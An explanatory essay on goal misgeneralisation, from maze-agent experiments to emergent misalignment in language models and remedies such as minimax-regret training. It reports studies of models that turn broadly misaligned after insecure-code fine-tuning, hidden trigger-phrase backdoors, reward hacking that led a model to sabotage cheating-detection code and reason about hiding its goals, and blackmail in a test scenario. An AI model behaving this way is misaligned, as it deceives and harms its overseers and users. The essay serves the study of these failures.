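Brown and Young measured inductive bias by training many agents that differed only in their goals. Each agent learned from images to find one object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes where each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. Reaching the object earned 1 point, every other move subtracted 0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. When a red cross is the only object in the maze, "go to the cross", "go to the red thing" and "go to the object" all earn the same score.

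Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) made twelve goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each with a different red or black object as its second goal. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one channel of the image, so the results should mirror each other. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. Another 190 agents, trained in mazes that often held a second, worthless object as a distractor, brought the total to 298.

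Each test maze contained two objects. A new colour (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond) increased the number of objects to 24, which form 276 pairs. Every agent went through 100 mazes for each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The agents might have chosen erratically, or in circles, going for A over B, B over C and C over A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that

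P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If an agent chooses A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, these scores imply odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly identified which object the agent chose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to choose between.

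Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, which agrees with earlier studies of convolutional networks, but the effect depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross was the most influential feature, and black was the least influential, probably because the walls were also black. Training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion.

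Preferences from early training persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross valued red even more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences a good deal when the goals shared a feature, but made little difference when they had nothing in common.

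### Calculating preferences from the training history

The scores describe an agent's preferences after somebody has watched it choose. Brown and Young also wanted to predict them from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise.
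2. Start with ten equal numbers, *w*. The value of an object is *v* = φ · *Sw*, where *S* is a 10-by-10 table that specifies how fast each feature gains value and how much of that spills over to other features.
3. Convert values into choices. With objects *a* and *b* in the maze, the probability of reaching *a* is e<sup>*v*<sub>a</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*v*<sub>a</sub></sup> + e<sup>*v*<sub>b</sub></sup> + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
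4. Simulate a stage of training. If the goal is alone in the maze, the probability of reaching it is Π = e<sup>*v*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*v*</sup>). Change *w* in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases Π + τ*h*(Π). The function *h*(Π) = −Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, so a larger τ produces a less reliable agent.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new goal, starting from the *w* that the first stage produced.
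6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to reduce the difference.

Step 6 fits 57 numbers in total, and all 298 agents share them.

Each step of the simulated training changes *w* by an amount proportional to (1 − τ*v*)*S*<sup>T</sup>φ, so learning stops when the value of the goal reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. If all values start at zero, training on goal *g* gives another object *o* the value

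*v*<sub>o</sub> = (1/τ) × (φ<sub>o</sub> · *SS*<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub>) / (φ<sub>g</sub> · *SS*<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub>).

The second factor measures how similar the objects are for this kind of network. It equals 1 for the goal itself and is smaller, sometimes negative, for objects that have less in common with the goal. A second stage works the same way, except that it only has to make up the difference between the new goal's current value and 1.43.

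Brown and Young's fitted table gives the following approximate values for three objects, treating the slightly negative starting value as zero.

| Object | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | −0.24 | 0.28 |

After training on a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.60, because it is red. The second stage adds only 0.83 instead of 1.43, so crosses in general gain less, and the blue cross ends at 0.28 instead of 0.90. By this calculation, the agent in the last column even prefers the red diamond to the red cross, its most recent goal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer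 surprises it. The standard model of such learning partly inspired Brown and Young.

To test the method, they fitted it to some training histories and used it to predict the choices of agents with other histories. The table shows the average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Random quarter of histories held out | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
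|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column is the most impressive, because the method was fitted without any data from a second stage of training and its error was still only about half that of guessing. Ignoring the order raises the error only slightly, so order effects exist but account for a small share of the differences between agents. On the data used for fitting, the method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when the calculation leaves out how often the agent reached neither.

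It is unclear how far this extends beyond the mazes. The study used one architecture and one training algorithm, and trained a single agent for each history. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. That suits coloured shapes, but a goal such as "write useful code" has no obvious list of features to add up.

### Shape in one maze, colour in another

Langosco and colleagues had run a similar test in 2022 and got the opposite result. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. Then they offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Not counting cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it followed colour and not shape. (The closeness to Brown and Young's 89.73% is a coincidence, as that figure measures how well scores predicted choices.)

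Chance is an unlikely explanation, since with 102 trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 94%. The two studies differed in their mazes, images and objects, and possibly in details of the networks, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Brown and Young's results suggest that the objects alone could explain the difference. With the same network and training, their red-cross agent followed shape and their red-diamond agent followed colour. In the maze that Langosco and colleagues used, a thin diagonal line may be a weak shape cue, or yellow a strong colour cue. Their experiment had only one training object, so it can't separate these possibilities.

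"Networks prefer shape" is therefore too coarse to use as a prediction. To predict whether a network will follow shape or colour, a designer needs measurements from the same kind of network on similar images, with shape and colour varied independently. Langosco and colleagues found that even two components of the same CoinRun agent, one that chose moves and one that estimated future reward, had learned different proxies from the same levels.

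### When narrow training changes a language model broadly

A maze agent starts with random parameters, whereas a language model starts its final stages of training with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining about people, characters and kinds of writing. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the model's bias towards some rules over others. A rule may be easy for the model to learn if it can be built from concepts the model already has.

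In *Emergent Misalignment*, the best-known example, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI systems should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

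The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act with bad intentions". Most people would have called the narrow rule simpler and expected the model to learn it.

Two control experiments show that the insecure code alone was not responsible. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. In a further experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so testing it with ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

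Harmless training data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for 208 species of birds, taken from a nineteenth-century book. The model then tended to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in that century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's tastes and life, none of which was enough on its own to identify him. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

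The "inductive backdoor" of the title is a trigger that never appears in the training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where it protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from the model's existing knowledge of the films, so searching the fine-tuning data for suspicious examples would not have revealed either.

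Those experiments used purpose-built datasets, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) used real training tasks. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its actual goals.

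### Explanations for the broad change

One explanation is that the model infers a character. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of author, and a model has to infer which kind wrote a text to predict it well. Suppose the odds that a malicious author is behind the assistant's answers are initially 1 to 99, and that such an author is twice as likely as other authors to write each example of insecure code. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, to about 10 to 1. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but it may push the model in the same direction. A malicious character would also answer questions about ruling the world differently.

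The control with the computer security class supports this account, because an innocent request removes the evidence of bad character without changing the code. MacDiarmid and colleagues found further support when they tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that cheating on the tasks is acceptable. The model cheated just as much, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) also reports a pattern of activity inside a fine-tuned model that was associated with morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so.

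*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation closer to simplicity bias. The researchers could train models to give bad advice in one field and behave normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changes in other fields. The broadly misaligned version fitted the training data better for a parameter change of the same size, and it was more stable when the researchers disturbed the parameters slightly. The two explanations are compatible, because if a model already represents "malicious character" as a single direction, moving in that direction takes less adjustment than building a new rule about code.

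A third idea, that fine-tuning merely removes safety training, fits the evidence less well. Models that had lost their safeguards would comply with harmful requests, but the models trained on insecure code often refused such requests, and refused more often than models that Betley, Tan and colleagues had trained to comply.

The character account suggests predicting which rule training will favour by asking what sort of author would have produced the training data, and what else that author would do. The question is useful, but nobody knows how reliable the answers are. Many people would have said that a writer of old bird names is an ornithologist or a historian. When Chen and colleagues asked language models whether a particular dataset would cause a particular failure, the models were only about as accurate as guessing.

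### Selection during reinforcement learning

In the code and bird examples, the model imitated fixed answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts, so the outcome depends on which ways of thinking the model already uses and how much reward each one gets. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes this as selection among motivations. A high reward makes the model better at the behaviour and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on.

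*Physics of RL* tries to model this picture mathematically, to work out when training would select for reward-seeking, which here means habitual reasoning about how to get reward. An AI system can score perfectly without such reasoning, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation. The toy model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that approach the task directly. The success rate of each kind rises with practice, up to the same maximum, and rises faster the more often the system uses that kind. Practice in one environment also helps somewhat in others.

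A simple version of such a model shows what these assumptions imply. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about reward, *s* its success rate when it does, and *d* its success rate when it works directly. The average reward is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If training adjusts the log-odds of *p* in the direction that raises this average, at a learning speed α, then

rate of change of the log-odds = α*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *d*).

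Reasoning about reward becomes more common if it succeeds more often than direct work, and less common if it succeeds less often. While *p* is small, the equation implies that 1/*p* falls at a constant rate, α(*s* − *d*). Since 1/*p* starts at 1,000 when *p* = 0.001 and at 10,000 when *p* = 0.0001, the rarer habit takes ten times as long to become common. A habit that is rare initially gets few chances to earn reward, so it grows slowly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses them to argue that a model's state just before reinforcement learning deserves close attention.

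Meanwhile, direct skill is improving, because the model works directly most of the time. If *d* catches up with *s* before *p* has grown, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare. *Physics of RL* describes two ways reward-seeking can win in a single environment. Either it succeeds more often from the start and direct skill improves too slowly to close the gap, or it starts with the same success rate and improves faster.

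More environments change the race. Suppose there are *N* similar ones, and each passes on a share *c* of what the model learns there to each of the others. The learning speed then becomes

α[1 + (*N* − 1)*c*].

With *c* = 0.1, a model learns 11 times as fast from 101 environments as from one. Suppose reasoning about reward transfers in this way but direct skills do not, since knowing how to fix one kind of bug does not help with booking flights. Then enough environments will let reward-seeking take over, however rare it was at the start. In this simple version, a starting probability ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many environments. The post's simulations gave a boundary of the same general kind, close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. It held when the environments differed in difficulty, learning speed and similarity to one another, provided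 that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

The argument depends mostly on those provisos, which the post does not test on real models. The post also treats every attempt as purely one kind or the other, and assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. The second assumption is surely false in many cases, since a model that reasons about how to get a high score for its code still has to write the code. The author regards the details as unrealistic and proposes experiments on small language models to measure the advantage, the learning speeds and the transfer separately.

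### Why variety may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure such pressures in real training. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour that can become more or less common, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework gives a quantitative account of which training pressures make a trait more common, and van der Weij and colleagues checked it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

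Ordinary calculus shows why one might expect this. Let *T*<sub>i</sub> be how often a trait occurs in environment *i*, and *R*<sub>j</sub> the average reward in environment *j*. A small training step of size η, shared equally among *N* environments, changes the trait by approximately

Δ*T*<sub>i</sub> ≈ (η/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> ∇*T*<sub>i</sub> · ∇*R*<sub>j</sub>,

where ∇ denotes the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the quantity fastest. Each term in the sum records whether a change that earns more reward in environment *j* also makes the trait more common in environment *i*. For a trick that works in only one environment, only one term is positive. If that term equals *g*, the trick gains η*g*/*N*. For a strategy that pays equally everywhere and uses the same parameters each time, all *N* terms equal *g* and the gain is η*g*. With 100 environments, the general strategy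 therefore grows 100 times as fast. Put differently, if a developer divides 1,000 training steps among 100 environments, each local trick gets ten steps' worth of practice and the general strategy gets all 1,000.

Many strategies are general in this sense, and most of them are desirable. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic. Reading the instructions carefully also helps in almost every task, as does trying to do what the designers want if the graders are good. Variety therefore favours reward-seeking over local tricks, but not, by itself, over the intended rule. Which of those two is favoured depends on how often they require different behaviour in training and which one the grader then rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several related motivations that would do as well as possible in training, and that there is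 no reason to expect it in particular to emerge. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting can let well-aligned motivations score nearly as high.

The model may also learn no general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between different objectives. If the model can easily tell which objective applies, it may learn a separate policy for each one. In other conditions it may settle on a generalist strategy or keep switching between strategies during training. The calculation above is consistent with separate policies, because the terms for different environments are zero when the model uses different parameters for each.

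Some evidence suggests that intended traits can spread too. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic situations calling for traits such as truthfulness improved its models on a wide range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public data on GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models. After 100 training steps, the model did better in fields the training had not covered and on separate alignment tests, and it was harder to push into a bad persona. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data were not good enough to improve those models, which also had less room for improvement.

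Results on reward-seeking also vary between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured an increase during training in versions of OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no increase. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or not varied enough, or the model may have reasoned about graders too rarely to begin with. The toy model is consistent with any of these explanations, and choosing between them would require measuring the starting habit and the transfer between environments in both models.

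## Choosing training data on which the rules disagree

A designer who can identify a rival rule can address it directly by including training cases where it disagrees with the intended rule, so that following the rival earns less reward. In CoinRun, the designer can move the coin away from the right-hand end in some training levels. An agent that runs past the coin in those levels earns nothing instead of the usual 10 points for reaching it.

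Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to skip the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. The levels had always varied in layout and obstacles, so the agents learned to move skilfully. They could not learn from this variety to go for the coin rather than the end of the level, because changing the layout and obstacles still left the coin at the end.

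An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. To account for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end hit the visible coin more often than that, so they may have learned a weak attraction to coins as well as the habit of going right.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures how far two rules overlap using a "spurious ratio", the proportion of cases in a dataset where a rival rule gives the same answer as the correct one. At a ratio of 1, the dataset cannot distinguish the two rules. For a yes-or-no question, a ratio of 0.5 means the rival's answer doesn't help predict the correct one, and a ratio of 0 means the rival is always wrong. If we count levels in the same way, the original CoinRun training had a ratio of 1, and placing the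 coin randomly in 2% of levels lowered it only to about 0.98.

A second experiment was less encouraging. A mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and when the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied its size from 1 (the corner itself) to 16. The larger the region, the better the mouse did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

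The two results may differ because the rival rule lost more reward in one case than in the other. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin loses the whole reward for that level. If the cheese is always near the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around loses only a few steps. Cases where the rules barely disagree do little to train out the rival rule, even if there are many of them.

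### Why an imperfect proxy can survive

Suppose a share α of training levels are discriminating cases, and following the proxy reduces reward by an average of *c* in each of them. Across all training levels, the average reduction is then α*c*. Real training never finds the exact maximum average reward, but stops within a small distance ε of it. If α*c* is no greater than ε, training can stop at an agent that follows the proxy everywhere.

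Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They scale rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, so *c* cannot exceed 1 and the proxy can survive whenever α ≤ ε. In new conditions where discriminating levels are common, the same agent can do very badly. The theorem allows the two goals to disagree rarely in training, whereas Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous goals required them to agree on every training distribution.

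The theorem concerns only what is possible and does not account for inductive bias. Whether training stops at the proxy depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Adding discriminating levels by hand works only if the designers know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective so that an automatic search finds them. The objective uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. For a policy π and a level θ,

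regret(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where *V* is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of *V* over a fixed set of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible.

The table compares these objectives for three invented mice. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in 1%. A perfect mouse would score 1 in every maze.

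| Mouse | Score, cheese in corner | Score, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese, perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the corner | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.991 | 0.90 |

The mouse that goes to the corner has a higher average reward than the clumsy mouse and is within 0.01 of the perfect one, but its highest regret is far worse than either's. To make the clumsy mouse better on average, a designer would have to raise α, the share of mazes with cheese elsewhere, above 2.2%. At that share, the corner mouse's average reward, 1 − 0.9α, falls to the clumsy mouse's 0.98.

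A second theorem guarantees a bound on the agent's regret. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret on any mixture of levels, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner. An agent that sees only part of the level may be unable to avoid some regret, so the bound is looser in that case.

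Maximising the worst-case reward can fail when some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every mouse scores 0, so every mouse has a worst-case reward of 0 and there is no basis for choosing between them. The regret in that maze is also 0, because no mouse could have done better, so a search for high regret selects other mazes, where the mouse's choice affects its score.

### What the grid-world tests found

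In practice, a program called the adversary chooses the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between searching for levels and training on them:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimate the agent's current regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
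3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. When the agent masters a level, regret on that level falls and other levels replace it.

The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels in three small grid worlds. In the last world, the mouse needed a key to open each chest and earned reward only for chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

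| Task | Proxy | Discriminating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these proportions, agents from ordinary training did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy on those where it conflicts with the intended goal. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every task. In the dish task, much longer ordinary training made the agents only slightly more robust.

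Regret-based training usually needed fewer discriminating levels. When the cheese was in the corner, all versions generalised correctly at a 1% share of discriminating levels, and some did so at lower shares. As the theory predicts, the adversary raised the proportion of discriminating levels in training well above their natural share. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

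Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score for each level, which a route-finding algorithm could compute for the mazes. Most tasks have no such algorithm, so the practical method substitutes the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. In the keys task, this estimate misled the adversary. A mouse that focuses on collecting keys seldom gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests, so its best score stays low and its estimated regret is small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

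The adversary also has to find a level on which the rules disagree before it can repeat it. When the training distribution contained no such level, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the random edits could create one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. So designers still have to supply a range of levels wide enough to include such levels, but they do not have to recognise them.

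That is feasible for mazes, and perhaps for robots in simulators. It is much harder for an assistant that deals with people, because nobody can generate every situation or calculate the best possible outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries. If so, the remedy could improve as AI systems do, but the experiments do not test this.

### Learning several rules and choosing one

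Sometimes designers have examples of new conditions but no labels for them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a set of chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest drain to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain and miss patients still waiting for treatment. A hospital might have plenty of unlabelled X-rays from untreated patients even if nobody had noticed the problem with the drain.

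Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output "heads", each of which learns its own rule. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones also include cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis works in two stages:

1. Train all the heads to label the labelled pictures correctly, with a penalty if their answers on the unlabelled pictures depend on each other.
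2. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Ideally, one head learns to classify images by the animal and another by the background, and the label on a single image of a cow in the desert shows which head to keep.

The penalty in the first stage is the mutual information between two heads' answers *a* and *b*:

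Σ p(*a*, *b*) log<sub>2</sub> [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))].

This penalty is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A penalty on agreement would be simpler, but a head could avoid it by recognising the animal and giving the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. The table compares the two penalties for a head that goes by the animal, when the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of the four combinations.

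| Rule of the other head | Agreement on unlabelled pictures | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | 100% | 1 bit |
| Go by the animal and give the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
| Go by the background | 50% | 0 bits |

Only the head that uses a different feature avoids the penalty. But this depends on how often animal and background match in the unlabelled pictures. If they still matched in 90% of them, the mutual information between the two heads would be about 0.53 bits, and DivDis might learn some other pair of rules. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method that trains models to disagree on unlabelled data. By the same reasoning, it should work best when the rival rule gives the wrong answer on most of that data, meaning a spurious ratio near 0.

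In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new conditions than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128. So few labels are enough because they are only used to choose between rules that have already been learned, and because DivDis picks cases to label where those rules disagree. If the pictures were chosen at random, the rules would often all agree on them, and labeling those pictures would not help choose between the rules.

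The person can choose the intended rule only if one of the heads has learned it. Lee and colleagues usually trained two heads, so if one learned to classify by the background and the other by the time of day, neither would have learned to classify by the animal. More heads can cover more possibilities. In their test on points in a plane, 20 heads together spanned the straight-line rules that fitted the data, but an image classifier can fit its data in far more ways.

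Designers who can produce their own labelled examples can sharpen the contrast with pairs that are nearly identical but have different labels. For example, changing "brilliant" to "tedious" in a copy of a film review changes the sentiment but leaves most other features the same. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) found such pairs in several existing image and text datasets. They trained networks so that the direction in which the output changes fastest lined up with the difference between the two members of a pair, and the networks did better on test data from other distributions.

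### A person's choice in CoinRun

Stuart Armstrong, who coined the term "model splintering", proposes responding to it with concept extrapolation, in which the system works out several ways to extend a concept to new conditions. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the idea to the coin task with an algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. During this exploration, it moved mainly right and saved the images it saw, but received no information about reward. From these images and the agent's earlier experience, ACE produced two hypotheses about what had earned reward, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.

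A person could then look at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and pick the correct hypothesis. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested this agent and three alternatives on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, without any training | 55.50% |
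| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the person's choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with the person's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% is only a small improvement on the untrained agent, which gets most of its coins by running into them by chance. ACE improved on the untrained agent by more than four times as much. ACE also turned back for coins it had passed, whereas the standard agent left them behind and kept jumping against the end wall.

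The version without the person's choice pursued the average of the two hypotheses, so it tried to achieve both goals. This compromise would be less useful when achieving one goal rules out the other.

The title also calls goal misgeneralisation solved, which is too strong a claim when the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels of one game. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine its hardest and most important step, which is coming up with the hypotheses "coin" and "right-hand end" out of everything that was true when the agent earned reward. A person can easily choose between the two once they have been identified.

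A language model can help choose such data. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) returned to the maze with cheese near the corner. They paused training two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a sample of the mouse's paths. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse could not distinguish the cheese from its location, and it suggested moving the cheese.

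The researchers ran the mouse in new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but did not train it there, because in some applications designers can't change the training environment or measure reward in a new one. Instead, they had GPT-4 choose the better path in each of 1,800 pairs from the new mazes. GPT-4 tended to choose whichever path came second, so they presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a reward model to its choices and used that model to supply the reward for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes.

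This improved generalisation for seven sizes of cheese region, most at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 had correctly preferred paths that led to the cheese, but in the training mazes every such path also led to the corner, so the better feedback favoured both rules equally and could not change which one the mouse learned.

### Behaviour that spreads

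Language model developers choose data on a much larger scale, and one obvious method is to delete examples of behaviour they do not want. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied versions of Gemini trained only to imitate responses written by another model, the "teacher". These versions sometimes got confused about the date, and they resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For both faults, the researchers found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed the fault, but deleting the prompts did not.

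This may be because deleting a case gives the model no example of what to do there, so it learns what to do from the teacher's other responses, whereas a replacement shows it what to do instead. Engels and Nanda still do not know exactly which features of the remaining data pass on the behaviour.

Unwanted behaviour can spread beyond the examples that taught it, as happened with insecure code, so wanted behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, such as health and law. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer.

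In many of the conversations, "do what the user asks" and "do what is good for the user" lead to different answers. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require updating the robots' software while most of them are working. The criteria reward an answer that limits any update to a few charging robots, rather than putting the whole fleet at risk, and states the remaining risk.

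These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations built independently of the new data, on subjects including deception, cheating on code and mental health. The model with trait training did better on 44, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

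Some of the gains might have come from overlap between the training conversations and the evaluations. To check, the researchers trained another model with the 5% limited to conversations about health, and tested it on other subjects. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

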